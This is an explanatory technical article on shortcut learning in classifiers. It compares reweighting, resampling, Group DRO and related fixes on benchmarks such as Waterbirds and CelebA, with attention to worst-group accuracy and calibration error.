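# Reweighting, Resampling and Last-Layer Retraining Against Shortcut Learning: Worst-Group Gains and Calibration Costs

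## Shortcuts, groups and the measures of a good fix

Shortcut learning is a trained classifier's tendency to base its predictions on a feature that correlates with the label in the training data but does not define it. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) collects examples. Image networks that recognise cows on grassland fail on cows at the beach, because they learned to treat grass as a sign of a cow. A network that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays did poorly on scans from new hospitals, because it had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and to use that hospital's pneumonia rate to make its predictions.

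The simplest remedies keep the network's architecture and change how much each example counts. Reweighting multiplies each example's loss by a weight, usually a larger one for rarer kinds of example. Resampling changes how often training draws each example. Last-layer retraining freezes a trained network and fits a new final layer on a held-out set, which is labelled data not used in the first training stage. These fixes can greatly raise accuracy where the shortcut misleads, but they can also lower average accuracy or make the predicted probabilities wrong. Whether a fix is good therefore depends on the measure used.

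### Waterbirds

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built the standard example by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on open water and 95% of landbirds appear in forest, so the background predicts the label but does not define it. This makes the background a shortcut, or spurious feature. The bird's shape is a core feature because it defines the label on any background.

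A group is the set of examples that share a label and a shortcut value, so two kinds of bird and two backgrounds make four groups. The group mix of a dataset is the share of its examples in each group. The counts below come from the supplement to *ExMap* (2024), a paper on finding groups without group labels. The last column gives the accuracy of a rule that uses only the background.

| Group | Training images | Training share | Test images | Background-only rule |
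|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 2,255 | 100% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% | 2,255 | 0% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% | 642 | 0% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 642 | 100% |

*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) and *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) misprint these four training counts. Both swap the birds, listing the 3,498 images as waterbirds on water. This must be an error, because Sagawa and colleagues describe their smallest group, with 56 images, as waterbirds on land.

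The background-only rule is right on 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 of the 4,795 training images, or 95.0%. It is wrong on every landbird over water and every waterbird over land. These two groups make up only 5% of the images, so the rule would score about as well on a test set with the same mix, and its overall accuracy would mostly hide the failure. The official Waterbirds test set puts half of each kind of bird on each background, so the rule scores 50.0% there.

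Ordinary training pushes a network towards such a rule. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) chooses the parameters $\theta$ that minimise the average loss over the $n$ training examples, and that average splits into groups:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(f_\theta(x_i),y_i)=\sum_{g}\frac{n_g}{n}\,L_g(\theta)$$

Here $n_g$ is the number of training examples in group $g$ and $L_g$ is the average loss within it. Waterbirds on land have a weight of 56/4,795, a little over 1%, so a network can do badly on them and still have a low average loss. The survey *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) explains that ERM favours the shortcut if it is also easier to learn than the core feature.

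Real networks perform somewhere between the background-only rule and a classifier that relies on the bird. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a common image network, with ERM until it fitted every training image. On test images, it scored 97.3% on average and 60.0% on its worst group. When they stopped training after one pass through the data, it scored 93.8% and 6.7%, close to the background-only rule.

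A network can fail in this way and still have learned a good deal about birds. In a version of the dataset that Kirichenko and colleagues generated, an ERM network scored 73.8% on its worst group, but the same network scored 93.7% when the backgrounds were replaced with plain grey. When they trained networks to name the background instead, the bird acted as the shortcut, and worst-group accuracy was 77.4% with birds in the picture and 93.1% without them. The same pixels can therefore be core for one label and a spurious shortcut for another.

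### Accuracy, precision and ranking

Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on whichever group the model classifies least well:

$$\text{WGA}=\min_{g}\;A_g,\qquad A_g=\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\mathbf{1}[f_\theta(x_i)=y_i]$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 otherwise, and the counts now refer to the test set. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) uses worst-group error, which is one minus this quantity. The measure does not weight groups by their size, but the estimate is noisy for a small group.

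Average accuracy equals $\sum_g \pi_g A_g$, where $\pi_g$ is the share of group $g$, so a model's average accuracy depends on the group mix used to weight it. In an invented Waterbirds example, model A resembles an ERM network and model B resembles one after a fix.

| | Landbird, land | Landbird, water | Waterbird, land | Waterbird, water | Average, training mix | Average, test mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
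| Model A | 99% | 80% | 60% | 95% | 96.9% | 86.8% |
| Model B | 94% | 91% | 90% | 92% | 93.4% | 92.2% |

The fix lowers average accuracy by 3.5 points on the training mix but raises it by more than 5 on the test mix. Published tables differ in which mix they use. Sagawa and colleagues (2019) weight the Waterbirds test groups by their training shares, which is how one network can have an average accuracy of 97.3% and a worst-group accuracy of 60.0%. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a comparison of 20 methods on 12 datasets, defines average accuracy over all test samples without reweighting, and uses "adjusted accuracy" for accuracy on a dataset with equal groups. Model A's average accuracy would be about ten points lower under the 2023 definition than under the 2019 one.

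Precision is the share of positive predictions that are correct, $TP/(TP+FP)$, where $TP$ counts true positives and $FP$ false positives. It also depends on the mix of groups. On the training images, the background-only rule classifies 1,241 birds as waterbirds, of which 1,057 are correct, a precision of 85.2%. On the test images, 642 of 2,897 are correct, or 22.2%. Worst-group accuracy does not directly measure precision. Every example in a group has the same label, so accuracy within a group is recall, the share of true cases that the model finds. A model can raise recall on rare waterbirds by classifying more landbirds as waterbirds too.

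AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counted as half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ordering. Because AUROC measures only ranking, a good value is no evidence that the probabilities themselves are right. For example, adding ten percentage points to every probability below 80% and squeezing the rest, in order, into the range between 90% and 100% would leave AUROC unchanged.

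### Calibration and its standard error measure

A model is calibrated when its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies, so about 80% of the cases it gives a probability of 80% should be positive. Much of the analysis of calibration replaces the probability $p$ with its log-odds, or logit, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, and 80% has log-odds of $\log 4\approx 1.39$. Log-odds are convenient here because balancing changes the class proportions, and the resulting shift in predicted probabilities is a simple addition to the log-odds.

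Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses miscalibration into one number. One sorts the predictions into bins by confidence, the probability that the model assigns to the class it predicts. Within each bin $b$ one compares the mean confidence with the accuracy, and then averages the gaps, weighted by the number of predictions $n_b$:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{b}\frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_b-\text{conf}_b\bigr|$$

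Here is the calculation for 1,000 invented predictions in three bins.

| Confidence | Predictions | Mean confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap (points) | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–70% | 200 | 60% | 130 | 65% | 5 | 0.2 × 5 = 1.0 |
| 70–90% | 300 | 80% | 210 | 70% | 10 | 0.3 × 10 = 3.0 |
| 90–100% | 500 | 95% | 465 | 93% | 2 | 0.5 × 2 = 1.0 |

The ECE is 1.0 + 3.0 + 1.0 = 5.0 percentage points. The model's mean confidence (83.5%) exceeds its overall accuracy (80.5%) by only 3.0 points because underconfidence in the lowest bin partly offsets overconfidence in the other two. ECE prevents this cancellation by using the absolute value of the gap in each bin.

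Overconfidence and underconfidence still cancel within a bin, so ECE can be zero even when a model is miscalibrated in every group. Suppose a model makes 1,000 predictions at 80% confidence, half in a group where it is right 95% of the time and half in a group where it is right 65% of the time. Accuracy in the bin is 80% and the ECE is zero, yet the model is 15 points underconfident in the first group and 15 points overconfident in the second. When one group is rare, its error can be far larger. If 950 of the predictions come from a common group with 82% accuracy and 50 from a rare group with 42%, the bin holds 779 + 21 = 800 correct predictions. The ECE is again zero, but the model is 38 points overconfident in the rare group. If the same model is used where the two groups are equally common, accuracy drops to 62% and the ECE rises to 18 points.

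Errors can also cancel between classes. Suppose a model's probability for "waterbird" is always ten points too high. When it gives 90%, 80% of the birds are waterbirds. When it gives 10%, none are, so the model predicts "landbird" with 90% confidence and is always right. If a confidence bin holds equal numbers of both cases, its accuracy and average confidence are both 90%, and the measured error is zero. Binning by the probability of "waterbird" would reveal the ten-point error. A two-class ECE is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper reports which kind of binning it used, particularly after a fix that pushes probabilities towards the rarer class.

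The number of bins also changes the result. For a fixed set of predictions, merging bins can lower ECE but never raise it, and splitting them has the opposite effect. With a single bin, the table above gives an ECE of 3.0 points instead of 5.0. If each prediction has its own bin, even a perfectly calibrated model that always gives 80% gets a high ECE. Each correct prediction contributes a gap of 20 points and each wrong one a gap of 80, so the expected ECE is 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 80 = 32 points, all caused by the binning.

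Small groups have a milder form of the same problem. CelebA, a benchmark of celebrity photographs, has 180 images of blond men in its test set, or 12 per bin if they are spread evenly over 15 bins. In a bin of 12 predictions at 80%, a perfectly calibrated model would show an average gap of about 9 points by chance. The full test set of 19,962 images would have about 1,330 per bin and a chance gap under 1 point. A higher ECE in the rare group than overall is therefore weak evidence of worse calibration until one subtracts the ECE a perfectly calibrated model would show at that sample size, which a short simulation can estimate.

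### Four benchmarks

Most of the evidence on these fixes comes from Waterbirds, CelebA and two text datasets. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (2024) tabulates the group counts of all four.

| Benchmark | Task | Shortcut | Smallest training group | Does the test mix resemble the training mix? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Background | Waterbirds on land: 56 of 4,795 (1.2%) | No: each kind of bird is split evenly between backgrounds |
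| CelebA | Blond hair or not | Gender | Blond men: 1,387 of 162,770 (0.9%) | Yes: blond men are 0.9% |
| CivilComments | Toxic comment or not | Mention of a demographic identity | Toxic, no identity: 12,731 of 269,038 (4.7%) | Yes: that group is 4.8% |
| MultiNLI | Second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or neither | Negation word in the second sentence | Follows, with negation: 1,521 of 206,175 (0.7%) | Yes: that group is 0.7% |

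Group proportions in the training and test sets are similar but not identical. Women without blond hair are 44.0% of CelebA's training set and 48.9% of its test set. The CivilComments row uses a coarse division into four groups. Many papers instead evaluate on the 16 overlapping groups that Liu and colleagues describe, which are the toxic and non-toxic comments for each of eight identities. Yang and colleagues count only 1,003 comments in the smallest training group under a finer grouping. Worst-group accuracies from the coarse and fine versions are not comparable.

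Waterbirds also differs from the other datasets in its validation set, which often serves as the held-out set. It is balanced in the same way as the test set and contains 133 waterbirds on land, more than twice as many as the training set, which is four times as large. Sagawa and colleagues could arrange this because they made the images themselves, and they warn that tuning on a skewed validation set would be harder and noisier. A held-out set drawn at random from ordinary data is likely to be more like CelebA's validation set, which has 182 blond men among 19,867 images.

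The shortcuts also differ in strength. Yang and colleagues measure the link between label and shortcut by normalised mutual information, which is 0 for unrelated variables and 1 for a perfect match. Waterbirds scores 0.67, CelebA 0.11, MultiNLI 0.04 and CivilComments 0.02. In CelebA's training set, 24.2% of the women and 2.0% of the men are blond, so a classifier given only a person's gender would be most accurate if it always answered "not blond". It would be right 85.1% of the time but would miss every blond person. In CivilComments, too, toxic comments are the minority whether or not they mention an identity. The effects of class rarity and the shortcut are therefore hard to separate on these two datasets, and a fix's gain may come as much from correcting for the rare class as from reducing reliance on the shortcut. The benchmarks also have known defects, which limit what small differences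 between methods can show.

### What to settle before choosing

Whether model A or model B above makes fewer errors overall depends on the mix of groups. If the class proportions stay as they are in the Waterbirds training set and only the share of birds on the wrong background varies, model A makes fewer errors while that share is below about 23%, and model B makes fewer above it. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that improving robustness across groups lowers overall accuracy on the training distribution, and that some practitioners may rightly prefer the overall accuracy. Others will have reason to protect a group however rare it is, for instance when its members are patients. The choice of fix therefore depends on the group mix the model will encounter in use and how much an error in each group matters there.

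How to judge a fix also depends on whether people will rely on the model's probabilities or only on its decisions. A forum that hides every comment scoring above a cut-off needs the right comments to score above it, and it can choose the cut-off on held-out data even if the scores aren't accurate probabilities. A doctor who weighs a 20% risk of disease against the harm of a treatment needs that figure to be accurate for the patient's group as well as on average.

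## Balancing groups or classes while the whole network trains

The most direct remedy for ERM's neglect of small groups keeps the network and the loss function, changes how much each group counts, and trains every layer as before. The usual target is the plain average of the group losses,

$$L_{\text{bal}}(\theta)=\frac{1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G}L_g(\theta),$$

where $G$ is the number of groups. One can aim at it by weighting examples, discarding them or repeating them. On paper the three routes are nearly interchangeable. In a network large enough to memorise its training set they are not, and much of the research since 2018 concerns the difference.

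### The procedures

Let $N$ be the number of training examples and $n_g$ the number in group $g$. To weight the examples:

1. Count the examples in each group.
2. Give every example in group $g$ the weight $w_g = N/(G\,n_g)$.
3. Draw ordinary shuffled batches and minimise $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i w_{g(i)}\,\ell_i$, where $\ell_i$ is the loss on example $i$ and $g(i)$ its group.

The weights in each group add up to $N/G$, and the average weight is 1, so the loss keeps its usual scale. For a target mix with shares $a_g$ instead of equal groups, the weight becomes $a_g N/n_g$.

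To subsample:

1. Find the size $m$ of the smallest group.
2. Once, before training, keep $m$ random examples from each group and discard the rest.
3. Train with the ordinary loss on the remaining $G\,m$ examples.

To upsample:

1. For each place in a batch, pick a group with probability $1/G$.
2. Pick an example from that group at random, with replacement.
3. Train with the ordinary loss.

In an epoch of $N$ draws, upsampling uses each example $w_g$ times on average, so the same number serves as a weight in one procedure and as a repeat count in the other. Each procedure also has a class version, which puts classes in place of groups and needs no group labels. For Waterbirds the results are:

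| Group | Training images | Group weight | Kept by group subsampling | Class weight | Share after class balancing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 0.34 | 56 | 0.65 | 47.5% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 6.52 | 56 | 0.65 | 2.5% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 21.41 | 56 | 2.15 | 2.5% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 1.13 | 56 | 2.15 | 47.5% |

Group subsampling keeps 224 of 4,795 images, or 4.7%. Weighting keeps them all, but they are worth far fewer than 4,795. If losses have the same variance $\sigma^2$ within every group, the estimate of the balanced loss has variance $\frac{\sigma^2}{G^2}\sum_g \frac{1}{n_g}$. An average over

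$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{G^2}{\sum_g 1/n_g}$$

examples would have the same variance. For Waterbirds this effective sample size is 16/0.0245 ≈ 652, against 224 after subsampling. The 56 waterbirds on land cause 73% of the variance, and none of these procedures adds a single new image to them.

Class balancing, by contrast, leaves 95% of each kind of bird in this dataset on its usual background, so the background-only rule is still right on 95% of draws. On CelebA, class balancing makes the shortcut more useful. Before balancing, no rule based on gender alone could beat a constant answer. Afterwards, answering "blond" for women and "not blond" for men is right 71% of the time, compared with 50% for a constant answer. Class balancing does remove the rare class's handicap, raising the share of blond men from 0.9% to 2.9%.

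The names of these methods vary from paper to paper. Idrissi and colleagues call upsampling "reweighting", and *The Group Robustness is in the Details* calls subsampling "subsetting". A reader comparing results should check what the code did to the batches.

### Group DRO

Fixed weights do not guarantee equal losses, because some groups are harder to fit than others. Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO), which Sagawa and colleagues adapted to large networks in 2019, instead minimises the loss of whichever group is currently worst:

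$$\min_\theta \max_g L_g(\theta)=\min_\theta \max_{q}\sum_g q_g L_g(\theta),\qquad q_g\ge 0,\ \sum_g q_g=1.$$

The two sides are equal because the largest weighted average puts all its weight on the worst group. Training adjusts the group weights $q_g$ and the network in turn:

1. Start with $q_g = 1/G$.
2. Pick a group at random and an example from it, and compute its loss $\ell$.
3. Multiply that group's $q_g$ by $e^{\eta_q \ell}$, where $\eta_q$ is a step size, and rescale all the weights to sum to 1.
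4. Update the network with the gradient of $q_g\,\ell$.

Suppose the loss stays at 2.0 for waterbirds on land and 0.1 for the three other groups, with $\eta_q = 0.1$. After ten updates per group, the weight of waterbirds on land has grown by a factor of $e^{1.9}\approx 6.7$ relative to the others, from 25% to 69% of the total. Once its loss falls to the level of the others, the weights stop diverging. Sagawa and colleagues found that run time differed from ordinary training by less than 5%.

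Holding every $q_g$ at $1/G$ would turn the procedure back into upsampling. Sagawa and colleagues proved that if the loss is convex in the parameters, some set of fixed weights can replace the changing ones. For non-convex losses, which include those of neural networks, they gave a counterexample with two data points in which no fixed weights lead to the best worst-case solution. Even where suitable weights exist, finding them requires solving the Group DRO problem first.

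### Equal on average, unequal in noise

Weighting and upsampling give the same expected gradient. Weighting draws examples uniformly, so an example comes from group $g$ with probability $f_g=n_g/N$, and multiplies its gradient by $w_g=1/(G f_g)$. Upsampling draws from each group with probability $1/G$ and does not rescale the gradient. In both cases, the expected gradient is $\frac{1}{G}\sum_g \nabla L_g$.

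The spread around that average differs, as An, Ying and Zhu (2020), in *Why Resampling Outperforms Reweighting for Correcting Sampling Bias with Stochastic Gradients*, showed. Take their simplified case in which all examples in a group have the same gradient $v_g$. The expected squared length of one draw's gradient is

$$\underbrace{\frac{1}{G}\sum_g w_g\lVert v_g\rVert^2}_{\text{weighting}}\qquad\text{against}\qquad\underbrace{\frac{1}{G}\sum_g \lVert v_g\rVert^2}_{\text{upsampling}}.$$

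The variance is the mean squared length of the gradient minus the squared length of the mean gradient, which is the same for reweighting and upsampling. If the four Waterbirds groups have gradients of equal length, the mean squared length is 7.35 times as large with reweighting as with upsampling. This is because reweighting puts large weights on a few examples. With uniform sampling, a batch of 128 contains on average 1.5 waterbirds on land, each counted 21 times, and about 22% of batches contain none. Upsampling raises the average to about 32, each counted once.

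An and colleagues used a one-parameter example to show that this noise can change where training ends up. The first group's minimum is at $\theta=-1$ and the second's is at $\theta=1$. The second group makes up only 10% of the sample but 60% of the population, so $\theta=1$ is the better solution. With a learning rate of 0.5, each step near $\theta=1$ multiplies the expected squared distance from it by 0.55 under resampling and by 1.30 under weighting. Weighted training therefore drifts away from the better minimum and settles at the worse one, which remains stable.

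In this example, their stability conditions imply that the largest stable learning rate is 2 under resampling and $2/w$ under weighting, where $w$ is the group's weight. A group with a weight of 21.4 would therefore need a learning rate about 21 times smaller. They also analyzed long runs and found that, even with a small learning rate, weighted training is more likely to settle at the inferior minimum when the sample is skewed enough.

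These are artificial loss functions, in which the two groups never contribute to the parameter's gradient at the same time. In full-scale fine-tuning, *The Group Robustness is in the Details* found that the results of class weighting and class upsampling rise and fall in much the same way. The variance argument is a good reason to prefer a balanced sampler to large weights, but it doesn't explain why both can fail.

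### Why weights can stop mattering

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found early evidence that the effect of weighting fades as training goes on. They trained a convolutional network to tell cats from dogs, with 5,000 images of each and class weights from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly changed the share of test images classified as dogs. After 1,000 epochs, the effect of most weightings was indistinguishable from no weighting. On average, 82% of the differently weighted models agreed on a test image's label, compared with 78% of models that differed only in their seed. The 82% came from majority votes over nine seeds, which slightly raises it relative to the 78%. With BERT, a language model, on a paraphrase task, the effect took over 100 epochs to fade, whereas practitioners usually fine-tune it for three or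 four.

The explanation is easiest to see for a linear classifier on separable data, meaning data that some linear rule classifies without error. Write the parameters as $\theta=R\,u$, where $u$ is a direction of length 1 and $R$ is the size of the parameter vector. Let $m_i=y_i\,u\cdot x_i$, with labels $y_i=\pm1$, be the margin of example $i$, its distance on the correct side of the boundary. Once every margin is positive, increasing $R$ always lowers the logistic loss, so the loss has no finite minimum and $R$ keeps growing. For large $R$, the weighted loss on one example is close to

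$$w_i\,e^{-R m_i}=\exp\!\left[-R\left(m_i-\frac{\log w_i}{R}\right)\right].$$

Weighting an example therefore acts like subtracting $(\log w_i)/R$ from its margin. The largest and smallest Waterbirds weights differ by a factor of 62, whose logarithm is 4.1. At $R=10$ that amounts to a difference of 0.41 in margin, and at $R=1{,}000$ to 0.004. In the limit only the smallest margins matter, and gradient descent tends towards the direction that makes the smallest margin as large as possible:

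$$\hat u=\arg\max_{\lVert u\rVert=1}\ \min_i\ y_i\,u\cdot x_i.$$

No weight appears in this formula. In *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021) give an intuitive reason. A weight of 3 is the same as three copies of an example, and copies do not move the boundary that lies furthest from the nearest points.

Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, proved that any bounded positive weights lead to this same limit, and they bounded how quickly training approaches it. Their bound on the remaining gap shrinks as $1/\log t$ after $t$ steps, so halving it means squaring the number of steps, for instance from a thousand to a million. The weights affect the constant in this bound, so they can matter for a long time in practice even though they don't change the limit. They also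 showed that the weights have a permanent effect when no linear rule separates the data, because the errors then force a trade-off between examples.

Group DRO has the same problem, even though it changes its weights during training. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (2022) extends the argument to changing weights, provided they converge. The problem can also arise in nonlinear networks, since large networks can fit almost any training set. If every training example has a loss near zero, the average loss and the worst-group loss are both near zero, so minimizing one no longer conflicts with minimizing the other.

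### Early stopping, regularisation and other losses

The derivation suggests preserving the effect of the weights by stopping training before $R$ grows large or by penalising large parameters. Byrd and Lipton found that an L2 penalty, which adds a multiple of $\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ to the loss, restored some of the effect. Dropout, which switches off random units during training but does not limit the size of the parameters, did not. Batch normalisation, which rescales activations inside the network, also preserved some of the effect, though Byrd and Lipton could not establish why.

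Sagawa and colleagues had the clearest results on shortcut benchmarks. They raised the L2 coefficient from the usual 0.0001 to 1.0 on Waterbirds and 0.1 on CelebA, or else stopped after one epoch. Worst-group test accuracies for their ResNet-50 were:

| Training | Waterbirds, ERM | Waterbirds, Group DRO | CelebA, ERM | CelebA, Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual penalty, until it fits the training data | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
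| Strong L2 penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| One epoch | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% |

On CelebA, the first row matches the theory exactly, since Group DRO did no better than ERM when all training images were fitted. On Waterbirds it gained 17 points, so the weights still had some influence after 300 epochs. The ERM columns show that regularisation alone lowered worst-group accuracy, because a network that can no longer fit every image stops fitting the rarest ones first. Regularisation helps the worst group only when combined with an objective that gives those images more weight.

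MultiNLI behaved differently. Stopping BERT early raised Group DRO's worst-group accuracy from 66.4% to 77.7%, but a stronger L2 penalty gave no improvement.

Small groups also lose more accuracy between training and test. In the strongly regularised Waterbirds model, accuracy fell by 15.4 points from training to test in the smallest group and by 1.0 in the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss before selecting the group with the highest loss. With $C=2$, this adds 0.27 for waterbirds on land and 0.03 for landbirds on land, so training puts more weight on the smaller group. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell by 2.9 points. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose from 86.7% to 87.8%.

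A third option is to change the loss. The weights lose their effect because the logistic loss has an exponential tail. Wang and colleagues replaced that tail with a power of the margin, so that a confidently correct example has a loss roughly proportional to $1/(Rm_i)^{\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ is a positive constant. The factor $R^{-\alpha}$ is common to all examples, so it doesn't affect the limiting direction, which minimises $\sum_i w_i/m_i^{\alpha}$. If two examples with weights in the ratio 62:1 had to divide a fixed total margin, the heavier would get 7.9 times as much as the lighter with $\alpha=1$, whereas the logistic loss would eventually give them equal margins.

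In a model of class imbalance with far more dimensions than examples, Wang and colleagues proved that the maximum-margin classifier gets at least one in eight predictions wrong on balanced test data. Their loss brought the error towards zero as the sample grew, but it used a surprising weight, the cube of the class ratio, which is about 1,000 for classes at 10:1. With neural networks on CelebA and an imbalanced image set, its test accuracy was up to 9% higher than that of weighted cross-entropy. However, it adds another loss function to tune, and the usual weights are not guaranteed to be right.

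### Why discarding data can help

Subsampling can affect the final classifier even without regularisation, because removing points can change which ones lie nearest to the boundary. In Byrd and Lipton's cat and dog experiments, discarding images of one class clearly changed how often the network predicted each class, and weighting the loss to compensate did not undo the change.

Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues (2023), in *Why Does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?*, used extreme value theory to explain why discarding data can help. A maximum-margin boundary depends on the most extreme examples of each class, and a larger sample tends to include more extreme ones. Suppose two classes face each other in one dimension, with exponential tails of the same scale. The most extreme of 3,498 examples from the common class lies on average 8.7 units out, and the most extreme of 56 from the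 rare class lies 4.6 units out. The boundary halfway between them is 2.1 units too close to the rare class, whose error rate is then about 62 times that of the common class. Cutting the common class to 56 examples removes this average shift. The shift is smaller with thinner tails, such as those of a normal distribution, so the benefit depends on the data.

In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020), Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues described another mechanism, which Idrissi and colleagues later illustrated with a small linear problem. In this problem, each example has a shortcut that is easy to learn, a core feature that takes longer to learn, and 1,200 dimensions of noise. ERM uses the shortcut for the common groups and then memorises the exceptions by their noise. After group subsampling, the shortcut no longer predicts the label, so the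 classifier learns the core feature. Group upsampling also worked, but only if training stopped at the right time.

Upsampling with early stopping is a kind of subsampling. One epoch of balanced draws from Waterbirds includes each waterbird on land about 21 times but only 29% of the landbirds on land. Idrissi and colleagues make this point with CelebA, reporting that the best upsampled model had trained on 44% of the majority examples after three epochs. But their formula gives 44% after one epoch and over 80% after three, so upsampling quickly becomes less like subsampling as training continues.

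### Simple balancing against specialised methods

By 2021, researchers had claimed gains in worst-group accuracy for many specialised methods, and Idrissi and colleagues asked how much of the gain plain balancing would achieve. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on the two image benchmarks and BERT on the two text benchmarks. For each method and dataset, they tried 50 random combinations of settings, with five runs of each. They chose the settings and the stopping epoch by worst-group accuracy on a validation set with group labels. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of worst-group test accuracy, in percent. Just Train Twice, the method of Liu and colleagues, trains one model briefly and then repeats the examples it got wrong.

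| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 79.7 ± 3.7 | 85.5 ± 1.0 | 67.6 ± 1.2 | 61.3 ± 2.0 | 73.5 |
| Just Train Twice | 75.6 ± 7.7 | 85.6 ± 0.2 | 67.5 ± 1.9 | 67.8 ± 1.6 | 74.1 |
| Class upsampling | 82.9 ± 2.2 | 86.1 ± 0.7 | 68.0 ± 1.9 | 67.5 ± 0.6 | 76.2 |
| Class subsampling | 79.9 ± 3.3 | 82.4 ± 1.7 | 64.9 ± 1.4 | 51.2 ± 3.0 | 69.6 |
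| Group upsampling | 84.3 ± 1.8 | 87.6 ± 1.6 | 69.6 ± 1.0 | 72.0 ± 1.9 | 78.4 |
| Group subsampling | 85.6 ± 2.3 | 89.1 ± 1.1 | 68.9 ± 0.8 | 71.8 ± 1.4 | 78.8 |
| Group DRO | 86.9 ± 1.1 | 87.1 ± 3.4 | 78.0 ± 0.7 | 69.9 ± 1.2 | 80.5 |

Group DRO's lead comes entirely from MultiNLI. Without that dataset, group subsampling averages 82.2%, and group upsampling and Group DRO both average 81.3%. In 2019, Sagawa and colleagues had found Group DRO ahead of upsampling on Waterbirds (91.4% to 88.0%), CelebA (88.9% to 83.3%) and MultiNLI (77.7% to 64.8%). Only the MultiNLI gap clearly remains in the later results. Few MultiNLI sentences contain negation words, so the shortcut is mild, and Idrissi and colleagues suspect that full balancing does more harm than good there. Group DRO can instead adjust the amount of correction according to the losses.

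ERM reached 85.5% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds when its settings and stopping time were chosen by that measure, compared with 60.0% for the ERM network that Sagawa and colleagues trained to convergence. This tuning accounted for most of the improvement, and group subsampling added another 3.6 points. A paper that compares a carefully tuned fix with a poorly tuned baseline can therefore report a gain of almost 30 points, most of which comes from the tuning.

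Group labels were also most valuable for model selection. When Idrissi and colleagues selected models by average rather than worst-group validation accuracy, the drop in worst-group accuracy ranged from 10.4 points for group subsampling to 24.4 points for class subsampling. When they allowed only weak regularisation and no early stopping, group upsampling lost 12.0 points, Group DRO 10.3 and group subsampling only 1.5. This agrees well with the theory that the effect of weighting fades as training continues.

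Subsampling also looked much faster, at a median of 5 minutes per epoch, compared with 33 for group upsampling and 39 for Group DRO. But each of its epochs covers fewer images, and its best runs used more epochs. On CelebA, the best group-subsampling run processed about 45,000 images, compared with about a million for the best group-upsampling run. On Waterbirds, the best group-subsampling run processed more images than the best group-upsampling run, 39,000 compared with 14,000. The saving is therefore large on large datasets but may disappear on small ones.

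### Class balancing late in training

*The Group Robustness is in the Details* (2024) examined what happens without carefully choosing when to stop training. It fine-tuned ConvNeXt-V2 Base, an image network with 88 million parameters, and BERT until the training loss was close to zero, using standard settings and three seeds. On CelebA this took about three times the usual number of steps. All the balancing was by class, so the comparison left out MultiNLI, whose classes are already equal in size.

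| Benchmark | Larger to smaller class | Weighting and upsampling late in training | Subsampling | Best choice and its worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 3.3 : 1 | No collapse | Lowers worst-group accuracy | Mixture at 2:1, 81.1% |
| CelebA | 5.7 : 1 | Collapse | Helps | Subsampling, 74.1% |
| CivilComments | 7.8 : 1 | Collapse | Helps | Mixture at 3:1, 77.6% |

Where weighting and upsampling collapsed, worst-group accuracy ended no higher than without class balancing. The paper attributes this to overfitting, because both methods put heavy emphasis on the few examples of the rare group in the rare class, and the network memorises them over a long run. None of its experiments distinguish this explanation from the possibility that the weights' effect fades during training, which would also lead back to the unbalanced result. The remedy is early stopping under either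 explanation, and it appeared to mitigate the collapse when well tuned.

Subsampling failed on Waterbirds because the larger class contains a small group. Cutting the landbirds from 3,682 to 1,113 leaves about 56 of the 184 that appear over water. The paper describes the harm as a fall in that group's share, but upsampling by class lowers the share just as much, to 2.5%, so the damage must come mainly from losing two thirds of that group's distinct images. On CelebA, the larger class has tens of thousands of both women and men, and subsampling keeps all 1,387 blond men.

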